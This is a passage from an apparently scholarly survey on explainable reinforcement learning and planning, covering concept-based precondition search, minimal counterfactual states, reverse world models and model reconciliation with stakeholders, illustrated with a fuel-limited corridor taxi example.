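The formula assumes that a concept that isn't a precondition is equally common in states where the action works and in states generally. When the researchers checked this in one of their puzzles, the two frequencies differed by at most 0.018. To simplify the calculations, they also treated the concepts as independent, although they saw that many that people had suggested were correlated or described the same thing.

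With imperfect classifiers, the explainer can't rule out a concept after a single negative reading. Suppose a classifier is wrong 1 per cent of the time in each direction, and the concept is true in 80 per cent of states. If the action works while the classifier reports the concept as absent, the probability that the action requires the concept falls from 0.5 to about 0.05. A second such reading lowers it to about 0.002, below the 0.01 cutoff the researchers used to discard a concept.

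The explainer also needs a minimum probability of being right before it gives an explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest weighing the harm of a wrong explanation, including any loss of trust. For instance, if a wrong explanation does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the explainer should give no explanation that is less than 80% likely to be right.

### Foils that work but cost too much

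When the foil succeeds at a higher cost, there is no failed action to examine. The explainer instead looks for a lower limit on the cost of an action whenever certain concepts are true:

$$C^{\text{abs}}(\{c_1,\dots,c_k\}, a) = \min\,\{\,C(s,a) : c_1,\dots,c_k \text{ are true in } s\,\}$$

In one version of Sokoban, pushing the box costs 10 while a switch is off, and every other action costs 1. Suppose the agent's plan includes turning on the switch and costs 12 in total. A player suggests leaving the switch off, which would take three moves and five pushes. If the explanation includes only the fact that every action costs at least 1, the player's plan might cost as little as 8. Adding that a push costs at least 10 with the switch off raises that minimum to 53, which shows that the agent's plan is better.

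The program starts with one concept per action and adds more only if the total doesn't exceed the plan's cost. It estimates each limit from the lowest cost among its samples. A small sample may miss a lower one, so the estimate can be too high, and the explanation may overstate how bad the foil is.

### Tests in games and with people

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the search for preconditions in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player climbs ladders and ropes and avoids enemies. They counted an action as failed if it led to certain death or left the player in the same place. In one foil, the player walked left into a skull instead of jumping over it. The missing precondition was that there is no skull on the left.

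The search found the expected precondition for all four foils within 500 samples, but its confidence was only about 0.50 for three of them and 0.86 for the other. Those three preconditions were true in almost every state, so seeing them hold when an action succeeded was weak evidence that the action required them. If a concept is true in 99.95 per cent of states, even 500 successes raise a probability of 0.5 only to about 0.56. The search chose correctly because it had eliminated every other concept. A confidence threshold of 0.8 would have withheld three correct explanations, so an explainer should also consider how many rival concepts remain.

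Graduate students supplied the vocabulary for Sokoban, suggesting 25 concepts for one version of the game and 38 for another. The researchers used 18 and 32 of them. The search again found the right precondition and costs, with a confidence above 0.99 for the costs. The classifiers were more than 99 per cent accurate on average in both Montezuma and Sokoban, but scripts with access to the game's state had labelled their training examples. Most concepts had about 600 positive examples in Montezuma and about 200 in Sokoban, which is more than most stakeholders would label by hand.

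People then chose between explanations. Of 20 people who saw a failed foil, 19 preferred being told the missing precondition to being told only which action had failed. For foils that cost too much, the alternative was a list of what each action had cost. According to the main text, 16 of 20 people preferred the explanation based on concepts, but the appendix gives 14. The difference matters because only 16 is clearly better than chance (one-sided binomial tests give p-values of about 0.006 for 16 and 0.06 for 14). On average, people rated the completeness of the explanation they had chosen at 3.5 out of 5 for preconditions and 3.2 for costs.

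In the same researchers' Sokoban experiment, players who saw the missing precondition solved the puzzle about three times as fast as those who saw a saliency map. The 95 per cent margins on the average times were wide, about 13 seconds for the first group and 62 for the second. The researchers had discarded 12 of the 60 responses because those players didn't report looking at the explanation. All the players had studied five concepts and taken a quiz on them beforehand, so the result may not hold for people new to the vocabulary.

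### Newer ways to get the concepts

The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) treats this method as a form of model reconciliation for cases where the agent and the person don't share a vocabulary. More recent systems reduce the work of building one:

- *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, to turn pictures or descriptions into symbolic states. It relies on a simulator to predict what actions do, so it could replace the classifiers but not the search for preconditions.
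- Zhu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *PSALM-V*, have language models propose preconditions and effects, then revise them when an action turns out differently.
- *STRIPS-WM* (2026) learns both the concepts and the preconditions from images. Someone would still have to work out what the learned concepts mean before using them in an explanation.

These systems are for planning, so they would need to be tested separately as explainers. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) is closer to explanation. It uses recorded behaviour and queries to the agent to describe what the agent can do. The description is in the user's terms, even when those terms are imprecise.

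A recovered precondition shows why the stakeholder's plan would fail, but the agent's choice may not have depended on that precondition. A badly trained taxi that always turned left would get the same explanation, because the direct trip would still run out of fuel. To find out what the agent's choice depends on, the explainer has to query the policy.

### Finding the smallest change of state

Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, do this by changing the state and recording what the policy does. Their method needs states made up of separate features but no access to the agent's network. For numerical features, such as fuel, the distance between two states is the difference in value. For categories, such as whether the passenger is waiting or aboard, any difference counts as 1:

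$$d(s,s') = \sum_{j \in \text{numerical}} |x_j - x'_j| \;+\; \sum_{j \in \text{categorical}} \mathbb{1}[x_j \ne x'_j]$$

The search checks all the states one step away, then those two steps away, and so on, continuing outwards only through states where the agent takes its original action. The connected group of such states is the robustness region, and the nearest states where the action changes are the minimal counterfactuals. Because the search checks the actual policy in order of distance, the first change it finds is among the closest. It can stop at that distance, which saves time but leaves the region incomplete.

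A well-trained corridor taxi in cell 1, with 2 units of fuel and the passenger waiting, goes left. Excluding states where the taxi is stranded, the robustness region for "left" contains eight states: cell 1 with 1, 2 or 3 units of fuel and cell 2 with 2 units, each with the passenger either waiting or aboard. The taxi goes left in all of them because it has enough fuel to reach the station but not to finish the trip.

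The nearest state with a different action is cell 0 with 2 units, where the taxi refuels. That correctly answers "what would change this action?", but the stakeholder wanted to know why the taxi didn't go right. The nearest states where it goes right, cell 1 with 4 units and cell 2 with 3, are two steps away. The first is easier to explain because only the fuel differs. A search for a particular action should continue through states where the agent does something else, because a state with that action may lie beyond them.

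Elashkin and Grumberg tested the method on a standard taxi task without fuel. When a fully trained agent was about to pick up its passenger, the region had three states, which differed only in her destination. When the agent was driving towards her, the region had 125 states. In a simple navigation task, another agent moved forward in only two neighbouring states, and a shift of one cell made it turn instead. Interpreting the size of a region therefore requires knowing what the action should depend on, because a small region can be a sign of either a precise policy or a fragile one.

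The number of states to check grows quickly with the number of features. With 38 numerical features, there are 76 states at a distance of 1 and more than 73,000 at a distance of 3.

### States that could actually occur

The agent may never be able to reach the nearest state. The corridor taxi starts with 2 units of fuel, and refuelling fills its tank to 6, so it returns to cell 1 with 5 and never has exactly 4 there. The closest reachable state in which the taxi goes right is cell 0 with a full tank. That state is five steps away under Elashkin and Grumberg's measure, but the taxi can get there in two actions, and the stakeholder can see from it what the taxi is about to do.

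*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) criticises existing methods for ignoring this difference, since two states can have similar features but be many actions apart. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compared four methods on a simulated bike-sharing scheme with 38 features. Three of them searched through states the agent could reach, or could have reached by acting differently earlier. They took 35 to 191 seconds per explanation, and every state they found was plausible. The fourth, a neural network trained for about 16 hours, produced a state in under a millisecond, but 18 per cent of its states broke basic constraints, such as a limit on how many bikes a station can hold.

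Even the method that changed the fewest features altered 31 per cent of them on average, or about 12 of the 38. The network changed about 26. Anyone would find it hard to pick out the important difference from so many. The study didn't test the explanations on people.

A small change to a state can be much easier to read when the state is an image. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), a network generated altered screens from the game Space Invaders, and people used them to work out which of two agents was faulty because it couldn't see its own ship. After watching videos, 17 of 30 people identified the faulty agent. After studying the altered screens, 27 did, and 18 also named the fault. Another 30 people were instead shown the most similar real screens from a record of 25 million game steps. The number who identified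 the faulty agent fell from 19 to 14, a drop that could be due to chance. The real screens were often very different from the original, while the generated ones stayed close to it but weren't perfectly realistic.

### Running a world model backwards

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* presents another way to generate altered images. The agent is based on DreamerV3, which learns to predict the next state from the current state and an action. The researchers added a reverse world model, which predicts the previous state from the next state and the action that led to it.

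To train the reverse model, they took the agent's recorded experience, removed the rewards and reversed the order. They also shifted the actions by one place, so that each image was paired with the action that had produced it. In the corridor, a recording might run "cell 1, left, cell 0 with a low tank, refuel, cell 0 with a full tank". The reverse model would learn to predict the low tank from the full tank and "refuel", and then cell 1 from cell 0 and "left".

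When a stakeholder names an expected action, the forward model predicts where it would have led. The reverse model then predicts what the world should have looked like beforehand. By Bayes' rule, an ideal reverse model gives each earlier state a probability of

$$P(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t) \;\propto\; P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\;\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\;\rho(s_t)$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's behaviour in the recorded data and $\rho(s_t)$ is how often the state appears there. The method therefore favours familiar states in which the agent did choose the expected action.

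However, a perfectly accurate model could be useless. If the corridor taxi goes right from cell 1 with 2 units of fuel, it reaches cell 2 with 1 unit. Going right leads there only from the state the taxi was actually in, so the stakeholder would learn nothing new. The method is more helpful when the environment has changed since training, because the models then tend to predict the scene as it used to be. The explainer should also give the predicted state to the policy to check that the agent would take the expected action there.

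The researchers tested the method on 70 people. Agents had learned to make coffee from odd ingredients in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Each video showed an agent failing or becoming inefficient after the researchers had changed one thing in the environment. Everyone saw the video and four snapshots. For 37 people, each snapshot came with an image of what the agent had expected. Participants chose an object and a description of what had happened to it from lists of four, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

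| Change to the environment | Correct with the images | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the agent didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved a needed object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked a needed object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a needed object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

People who saw the images also reported more trust and satisfaction and a lower workload, and took about as long as the others. But the researchers deliberately overfitted the agents by training each in a single environment that never changed. As a result, the agents failed when anything moved, and their models' predictions were probably unusually clear. An agent trained in varied environments might cope with the change, or its model might predict a less definite picture. The study also didn't test whether people could use the images to control an agent by changing its surroundings.

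### What a changed state and a changed rule can reveal

In the corridor, a changed state shows that the taxi would have gone right with 4 units of fuel. This tells the owner how much fuel would have been enough, but not which rule sent the taxi left. Suppose a second taxi needed no fuel to move and used none, but earned a bonus of 5 for refuelling a tank with fewer than 4 units. It would also go left with 2 units and right with 4, so the changed state would look the same for both. Changing the rules can distinguish them. The original taxi goes right if the explainer drops the fuel requirement, while the second goes right only if the explainer removes the bonus.

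| | Changed state | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Example | With 4 units of fuel, the taxi would have gone right | If moving needed no fuel, the taxi would have learned to go right |
| Policy it describes | The one the agent has now | The one it would learn in a different task |
| What the explainer needs | Access to the agent's choices in other states | A task it can alter, and time to retrain the agent |
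| What it can reveal | Thresholds and accidental habits | The rule behind the behaviour |
| What it leaves open | Why the difference matters | How much fuel would have been enough |

One of the coffee-making agents had an accidental habit that made it do badly when an object it didn't need was missing. No rule of the task involved that object, so dropping a rule wouldn't have exposed the habit, and retraining might have removed it before anyone noticed. Changing the state can reveal the habit, although only 27 per cent of people spotted it even with the images.

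Besides features of the state, *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* lists goals, preferences between objectives, unexpected events and social expectations as possible causes of a surprising action. In one of its examples, a taxi takes a longer route because it is going to collect a second passenger. The most useful explanation is that the taxi would have taken the short route if its goal had been to deliver the first passenger. In an MDP, the explainer could test this by removing the reward for collecting the second passenger.

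An explainer can also use a planned set of changed states to check whether an agent has learned a particular rule. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) tests a model-free agent in Crafter, where collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. It examines the agent's critic, the network that estimates how much future reward to expect from a state. The paper compares the critic's estimates for four versions of each of many game states: with only a diamond, with only the pickaxe, with both and with neither. If the critic had learned the rule, its estimate should be highest when both were present. This was true in 96 per cent of cases, and in 88 per cent for a similar rule about iron. With random estimates, the figure would be about 25 per cent.

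The same test would work for the taxi. In cell 4 with the passenger aboard, having 1 unit of fuel instead of none should raise the critic's estimate a lot, because the taxi has one more cell to drive. In cell 5 it should make no difference, because the passenger only has to get out. If the estimate rose equally in both cells, the critic would only have linked a fuller gauge with more reward. Someone has to propose the rule before the test, perhaps after finding it by elimination. The test also covers only the critic's estimates, and the agent may not act on them well. The Crafter agent collected a diamond in only 35 per cent of its games.

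## Deciding what to tell a stakeholder whose model differs

The explainer may now have found a rule that the agent's choice depends on, such as the corridor taxi's need for fuel, but stating it may not clear up the stakeholder's surprise, because they may have other facts wrong too. Model reconciliation starts from what a particular person believes about the task and looks for corrections that would make the agent's behaviour look right to them.

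### From the stakeholder's model towards the agent's

The idea comes from automated planning. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, objected that earlier planners explained plans only in terms of their own model. If a person has a different model, a robot's best plan may look wasteful or impossible to them. An explanation is then a set of corrections, each of which replaces something in the person's model with what the robot's model contains. Write $\hat M$ for the corrected model, $\pi^*$ for the robot's plan and $\text{cost}(\pi, M)$ for the cost of a plan in a model, which is infinite if the plan doesn't work there. The explanation is complete if no plan is cheaper than the robot's in the corrected model:

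$$\text{cost}(\pi^*, \hat M) = \min_\pi \text{cost}(\pi, \hat M)$$

The transform search of Finkelstein and colleagues starts with the actual task and alters it until the retrained agent does what the stakeholder expected. Reconciliation instead corrects the stakeholder's model until the agent's actual behaviour is the best available under that model. It doesn't require retraining the agent, but the explainer has to know something about what the stakeholder believes.

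The two methods can give different answers. Suppose the owner of the corridor taxi doesn't know that each move needs and uses up a unit of fuel, has misread the gauge as showing 6 units instead of 2, and thinks a delivery pays 25 instead of 20.

| What the owner learns | Best first move in the corrected model | Does it account for the trip? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Right | No |
| The fuel rule | Right | No |
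| The fuel level | Right | No |
| The payment | Right | No |
| The fuel rule and the fuel level | Left | Yes |
| All three | Left | Yes |

A transform search would stop after one change, because the taxi goes right if the explainer either drops the fuel rule or treats 2 units as 6. But an owner who hears only about the fuel rule will assume that the taxi has plenty of fuel. The direct trip fails only because both facts hold, so the owner needs both to understand the taxi's behaviour, even though undoing either one would change it. Sreedharan and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a warehouse robot. An employee who thinks its battery is full will still be puzzled after hearing that it recharges at the docking station. A transform search is therefore a good way to find candidate facts, but the explainer should check that they are enough for this stakeholder.

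### How much to correct

Telling someone every difference between the models always gives a complete explanation, but it may be long. Chakraborti and colleagues search for the shortest one. Their program starts with the person's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on. It finds the best plan in each corrected model and stops when the robot's plan is equally good.

One example is Fetch, a mobile robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving, or it may topple over. One action, "tuck", does both. A person who knows of neither requirement sees no reason for the robot to tuck before it carries a block across the room. Telling them only that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain the action.

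That explanation can fail later if the person learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking lowers it. They will then expect a separate "crouch" action, and the plan will look wrong again. A monotonic explanation stays complete whatever else the person learns about the robot's model. For Fetch, the shortest one corrects the person's model in two ways, by adding that tucking also lowers the torso and that driving requires a lowered torso. The extra length is probably worthwhile for someone who will work with the robot for months, but not for a visitor who sees it once.

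To test the search, the researchers took standard planning problems and created the person's model by removing preconditions and effects at random. In two of the three domains, the models differed in 10 places, and the shortest complete explanations had only one to three corrections. In the third, a delivery domain, the models differed in five places, and the shortest complete explanations had four or five corrections. Search time rose quickly with the number of differences. On one problem, it went from 18 seconds with three differences to almost two hours with ten.

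Several explanations can also tie for shortest. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that people value such explanations differently even when they are equivalent in theory, so length alone is not enough to decide which one to give.

In a second paper called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) studied how people explain plans. In a mock search-and-rescue task, 22 people played the robot and corrected a teammate's map, which showed rubble in the wrong places. The 12 who had to show only that their plan was correct and optimal mostly marked every difference. The other 10 also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were the shortest complete ones.

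Another 27 people then judged whether a robot's plans were optimal, and could ask for corrections to their map in exchange for losing a few points. Most of those who asked reached the right answer. When the plan was already optimal on their own map, people still asked about a third of the time, perhaps because they weren't sure of their own planning. Rules about how a robot works may be harder to absorb than these corrections, because rubble on a map is easy to see and correct.

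A robot can avoid some explanations by doing what people expect. In the same study, the robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. Plans that already looked right to the person needed no corrections but had a cost of 16.

Reconciliation can also explain why no plan exists. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) applies it to systems that combine separate modes with continuous quantities, such as a water level. The method searches for an irreducible infeasible set, a group of constraints that can't all hold together, but could if any one were removed. In the corridor, a stakeholder might ask why the taxi can't deliver the passenger without refuelling. One such set contains four constraints: the delivery takes four moves, each move uses a unit of fuel, the taxi has two units, and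 it isn't allowed to refuel.

### When the explainer knows the stakeholder's model

In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan and colleagues extend the method to MDPs. The stakeholder's MDP has the same states and actions as the agent's but may differ in its transition probabilities, rewards, discount factor and chances of starting in each state. These numbers are the model's parameters. Let $\Theta$ be the set of all of them, $E$ the ones the explainer reveals, and $M^h_E$ the stakeholder's model once those parameters have the agent's values. Revealing them has a communication cost $\mathcal{C}(E)$. To explain the agent's policy $\pi^*$, the explainer solves

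$$\min_{E \subseteq \Theta}\; \mathcal{C}(E) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi^* \text{ being optimal in } M^h_E$$

Any $E$ that meets the condition is a complete policy explanation. Such an $E$ always exists, because the explainer can reveal everything. To explain observed behaviour, the explainer instead requires that an optimal policy of $M^h_E$ could plausibly have produced that behaviour.

The two conditions lead to different answers for the owner with three mistakes. The fuel rule alone explains the taxi's policy, because the best action in "cell 1, fuel 2" is the same wherever the episode starts. To explain the run, the explainer must also reveal the starting fuel level, because a run that starts with 2 units has zero probability in a model where the taxi always starts with a full tank.

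A plain MDP has separate parameters for every state and action, so the fuel rule is spread over many of them, which can raise its communication cost. Suppose an owner knows that the taxi has 2 units of fuel and that driving uses them up, but not that the taxi stops when the tank is empty. Telling the owner only that the taxi can't drive right from cell 3 with the passenger aboard and no fuel would account for the trip, and it corrects a single state-action pair. If every parameter has the same communication cost, this explanation has the lowest total, but hardly anyone would choose to give it. Counting the general rule as one item gives it the same communication cost, and the rule is far more useful.

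### When the stakeholder's model is only known to be coarser

An explainer may know that a stakeholder has a less detailed picture of the task, but not which facts are missing from it. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, address this case for deterministic planning, where an action always has the same result in the same state. They assume the stakeholder's model leaves out some facts but contains nothing false.

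Every combination of missing facts gives a possible model. The researchers arrange these models in a lattice, a network with the agent's full model at the bottom and one fact fewer at each step up. If the stakeholder might lack any of 12 facts, the lattice has 4,096 models. Removing a fact merges the states that differ only in that fact and drops any precondition that mentions it, so models higher in the lattice allow more plans.

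The stakeholder offers one or more foils, which here are plans they think would work. The explainer can discard every model in which any foil fails, since the stakeholder evidently doesn't hold it. The explainer then takes the coarsest remaining model and looks for facts that rule out the foils when added back. A coarser model allows more plans, so facts that rule out a foil there also rule it out in a more detailed model. The explanation therefore works for the stakeholder's actual model, without the explainer having to identify it.

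In the researchers' example, a Mars rover returns to its base before it samples a rock, and the operator asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock. The operator may not know about several battery thresholds or the rover's storage limits, but the explainer needs to mention only that sampling requires a battery level above 75 per cent.

With several foils, choosing the facts is a version of set cover, a standard problem in computer science. Given a collection of sets, each with a cost, the aim is to find the cheapest selection that contains every element. Here the elements are the foils, and each fact $p$ stands for the set $R(p)$ of foils it rules out. Its cost $C_p$ is the number of separate corrections it makes to the stakeholder's model. Deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large cases. The researchers use a greedy algorithm.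 It repeatedly picks the fact with the lowest cost per foil, counting only the set $F'$ of foils that are still unresolved:

$$p_{\text{next}} = \arg\min_p \frac{C_p}{|F' \cap R(p)|}$$

Suppose a taxi refuels and then takes a ring road to its passenger. Its owner suggests three direct routes instead, one over a bridge, one through a tunnel and one by ferry. The taxi has too little fuel for any of them, and each also has its own problem.

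| Fact | Foils it rules out | Cost | Cost per foil, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving needs fuel | All three | 7 | 2.33 | 3.5 | 7 |
| The bridge is closed | Bridge | 2 | **2** | – | – |
| The tunnel is too low | Tunnel | 3 | 3 | **3** | – |
| The ferry takes no taxis | Ferry | 6 | 6 | 6 | **6** |

The greedy algorithm picks the bridge, the tunnel and then the ferry, for a total cost of 11. Telling the owner only about the fuel would have explained why the taxi was going to the station, at a cost of 7.

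This case also shows a mistake in the 2018 paper, which puts the greedy cost at no more than $\ln k$ times the lowest possible cost, where $k$ is the largest number of foils that one fact rules out. With $k = 3$, that limit would be 1.10 × 7, or about 7.7, which is less than 11. The standard guarantee, as algnotes' *Set Cover / greedy algorithm* states it, uses the harmonic number

$$H(k) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k} \approx 0.58 + \ln k$$

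For three foils, $H(3)$ is about 1.83, so the limit is 12.8. If each fact rules out only one foil, $\ln k$ is zero, so no explanation could meet the stated limit. The error affects only the guarantee, and the algorithm is sound.

In practice, the greedy algorithm came much closer to the best answer than the guarantee requires. The researchers tested it on five planning benchmarks, hiding half of the predicates, which are the types of fact each domain uses. On Rover, a benchmark about planetary exploration, an optimal search with four foils found explanations with an average cost of 10.87 in 204 seconds. The greedy algorithm's explanations cost 11.42 and took 49 seconds. Revealing all 12 hidden predicates would have cost about 193. (The paper's table appears to have the headings for these last two numbers the wrong way round.)

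With four foils, the greedy algorithm found explanations whose cost was 1 to 7 per cent higher than the optimal ones across the five benchmarks, and it took 40 to 76 per cent less time. With a single foil, both methods found explanations of the same cost, and the greedy algorithm was faster on only two benchmarks. On Rover it took 19 seconds, compared with 8 for the optimal search, because it first works out which foils each fact rules out.

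No people took part in these tests, and the method would need changes before it could explain a reinforcement learning agent. It rules out a foil by showing that the foil fails. In a random environment, a fact may only make the foil less likely to succeed, so the explainer would have to decide how low the chance of success must be to rule the foil out. The method also can't rule out a foil that succeeds but earns less reward than the agent's policy. The reduction to set cover assumes that each fact rules out foils by itself, but if a car can run on either petrol or battery power, telling someone that the tank is empty doesn't rule out the trip until they also know that the battery is flat.

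### When the explainer has no model of the stakeholder

The second half of *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* deals with stakeholders whose beliefs are unknown. Sreedharan and colleagues predict which of the agent's steps will surprise people and how each possible message changes their surprise, without reconstructing their beliefs.

The explainer first prepares a set of messages about the task. People similar to the stakeholder then watch the agent, having seen some of the messages, and label each step as understandable or not. A learning algorithm uses the labels to train a predictor $\hat L$. For a step from state $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, and a set of messages $m$, the predictor gives 1 if people would understand the step and 0 if they wouldn't. To explain a run, the explainer chooses the messages that minimise

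$$\mathcal{C}(m) + \alpha \sum_{i} \bigl(1 - \hat L(s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}, m)\bigr)$$

The first term is the cost of giving the messages. The sum counts the steps that would still surprise the stakeholder, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of each one.

In the corridor, suppose the predictor predicts that two steps, driving left and refuelling, will surprise an owner who has seen no messages. Each message adds 1 to the score, each surprising step adds $\alpha$, and the lowest score is best. If $\alpha$ is 2, saying nothing scores 4. Giving both the fuel rule and the fuel level removes the surprise and scores 2. If the predictor predicts that owners will work out the rest from "the tank is nearly empty", that message alone scores 1 and is the best choice. If $\alpha$ were 0.4, saying nothing would score only 0.8, so the explainer would leave the owner mildly puzzled.

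The warehouse study tested whether real people's labels are regular enough for this to work. The robot had a full battery but was carrying a fragile box, which it had to take to station 1 for inspection. Each participant watched eight runs and, after the first, received messages from a set of seven in random order. The researchers used the answers of 38 of the 45 recruits to train a decision tree, which predicts a label through a series of simple tests. Its average score was 0.935 in ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on nine tenths of the data and tests on the rest.

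The tree predicted that people would find the robot's trip to the station surprising without a message, but would understand it after learning that fragile boxes need inspection there. They didn't need to be told that this box was fragile, because they could infer it from the trip. A complete explanation would have included both facts. In the 2018 map study, some participants left out facts for a similar reason. A teammate who sees the robot drive down a corridor that was supposed to be blocked doesn't need to be told that the way is clear.

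The score of 0.935 is hard to judge because the paper doesn't report what share of the steps people found understandable. If that share were 90 per cent, always predicting "understandable" would score 0.9. The finding that one message is enough is also a prediction from the tree, and the researchers didn't test it on a new group who saw only that message.

The method needs labels from people who resemble the stakeholder. Everyone in the study had read the same instructions and passed a short test on them. For more varied users, the researchers suggest sorting people into groups, training a predictor for each and working out a new user's group from their responses. The predictor learns only whether people accept a step, so it could favour a persuasive but false message.

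### When the disagreement is about rewards

A stakeholder may understand how the task works but weigh its goals differently. Kraske, Saksena and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation through Reward Model Reconciliation using POMDP Tree Search*, estimate those weights from one alternative action. They write the reward as a weighted sum of named features, $R(s,a) = \phi^{\mathsf T}\beta(s,a)$, and assume that the user knows the features $\beta$ but gives them different weights $\phi$. If the algorithm's weights are $\phi_a$, its action is $a_a$ and the user proposes $a_h$, the estimate $\hat\phi_h$ solves

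$$\min_{\hat\phi_h \ge 0} \|\hat\phi_h - \phi_a\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad Q^{\hat\phi_h}(b, a_h) \ge Q^{\hat\phi_h}(b, a_a)$$

The method therefore looks for the smallest change to the weights that would make the user's action at least as good as the algorithm's. The algorithm can't observe the state directly, so it uses a belief $b$, which gives a probability for each possible state. The calculation resembles the linear programme for the least change to the rewards, but it can alter only the weights of named features, so a person can discuss the result.

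In the paper's example, an algorithm sends two repair workers to three customers with heating and cooling faults. The penalty for leaving a fault too long is 250 at location 1 and 125 at each of the others. The algorithm sends both workers to location 1, and the user asks why one of them doesn't go to location 2. The estimate lowers the weight of location 1 from 1 to 0.68 and leaves the other weights almost unchanged. The researchers suggest telling the user that they seem to value the penalty at location 1 at about 70 per cent of the algorithm's figure.

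This wording is too confident because the calculation stops at the nearest weights for which the two actions are equally good. A user who gave location 1 a weight of 0.5 would probably have made the same suggestion. A safer wording would be that splitting the workers makes sense if a delay at location 1 matters at least a third less than the algorithm assumes. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that many sets of weights fit a single action, and that the estimate can be poor when the user's weights are far from the algorithm's. They present the example as a proof of concept and haven't tested the explanations on users.

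### When the agent may be the one that is wrong

The methods above treat the agent's model as correct, but robots also make mistakes about the world. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026), the user can also correct the robot, an arm mounted on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. The robot stores a list of known object types, the objects it currently detects, and a model of its actions and their preconditions.

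The user asks why the robot can't do something, such as pour from a bottle or pick up a "greenish cup". The question shows what the user takes to be true, so the robot doesn't need a full model of the user's beliefs. A language model compares the question with the robot's records in a fixed order:

1. If the robot doesn't know this kind of object, that is the explanation.
2. If the action is already possible, the robot tells the user so.
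3. If the robot hasn't detected the object, it reports that.
4. If the action lacks a precondition, the robot names it. Otherwise, the robot has never learned the action.

The user can then disagree. If the robot refuses a task because it has recorded the microwave as closed, the user can reply that it is open, and the robot changes its record. If the robot hasn't detected an object, it may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. A robot that accepts the user's corrections can also take on the user's mistakes.

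The researchers tested the system on 40 recorded situations, three times each, with a fairly small open-weight language model. Its explanations were correct every time for undetected objects and 79 per cent of the time for missing preconditions, and its suggestions for fixing a problem were right 78 per cent of the time. The same language model did worse on all three when it was given only the camera image and general information about the robot.

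Many of the errors about preconditions came from unclear names. The robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for a bag. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised the accuracy from 79 to 92 per cent, a gain of only four or five answers out of 33, across 11 situations. The researchers haven't yet run a user study. The system also explains only why an action isn't possible. It could tell the taxi's owner why the direct trip would fail, but it can't yet explain why one workable plan is better than another.

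*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar exchange. The person can start it by interrupting the robot, and the robot can start it when the person does something it did not expect. The dialogue can then update either side's model.

### Turning a model change into a sentence

Finkelstein and colleagues do not address how to translate transforms into ordinary language. The translation is easy to get backwards, because a transform describes the task as the stakeholder may have imagined it, while the explanation has to describe the task as it is.

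| Change that produced the expected behaviour | What to tell the stakeholder |
|---|---|
| Moving needs no fuel | The taxi needs fuel to move. |
| Treat 2 units of fuel as 6 | The tank has only 2 units in it. |
| The ice always holds | The taxi slides into the ditch one time in five when it crosses the ice. |
| Picking up requires 3 units of fuel | The taxi can pick up a passenger however little fuel it has. |
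| The passenger pays on boarding, and $\gamma$ is 0.9 | The passenger pays on arrival, and the taxi doesn't mind waiting for the money. |
| Merge all fuel levels | The taxi's choice depends on how much fuel it has. |

The last sentence is weak because merging states identifies a feature without showing what it does. The explainer should look up the rules that mention the feature and give the relevant one.

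Templates are usually enough for changes to single rules. Chakraborti and colleagues' program prints corrections such as "MOVE_LOC1_LOC2-has-precondition-HAND-TUCKED", which a template could turn into "the robot must tuck in its arm before it moves". Sreedharan and colleagues wrote one message for each group of related parameters in the warehouse. For example, "Robot slips with probability 0.25 at grey cells" covers every action in every grey cell, so people don't have to read a separate statement for each.

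The sentence should also include whatever makes the rule matter now. "The taxi needs fuel to move" leaves out the fuel level, which the owner in the first example had wrong. "Each move uses a unit of fuel, and the taxi has only two left" gives both the rule and the fuel level. If the owner has proposed the direct trip, the explainer can add that the taxi would run out of fuel when it reached the passenger.

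It is better to state facts about the task than to tell stakeholders what they believe. "You didn't know that the taxi needs fuel" may be wrong, since the taxi's owner might have known this and misread the gauge. "The taxi needs fuel" is true either way, and the owner can say whether they already knew it.

The right level of detail depends on the listener. In a demonstration by Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, a robot put away groceries but asked a person to place a jar of sugar on a high shelf. A layperson who asked why the robot didn't do this itself would be told that it couldn't reach the shelf. An expert suggested gripping the jar near the bottom. The layperson's explanation would not have addressed this suggestion, so the expert was told that this grip would make the robot's hand hit the table.

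## Helping a stakeholder who cannot follow the full model

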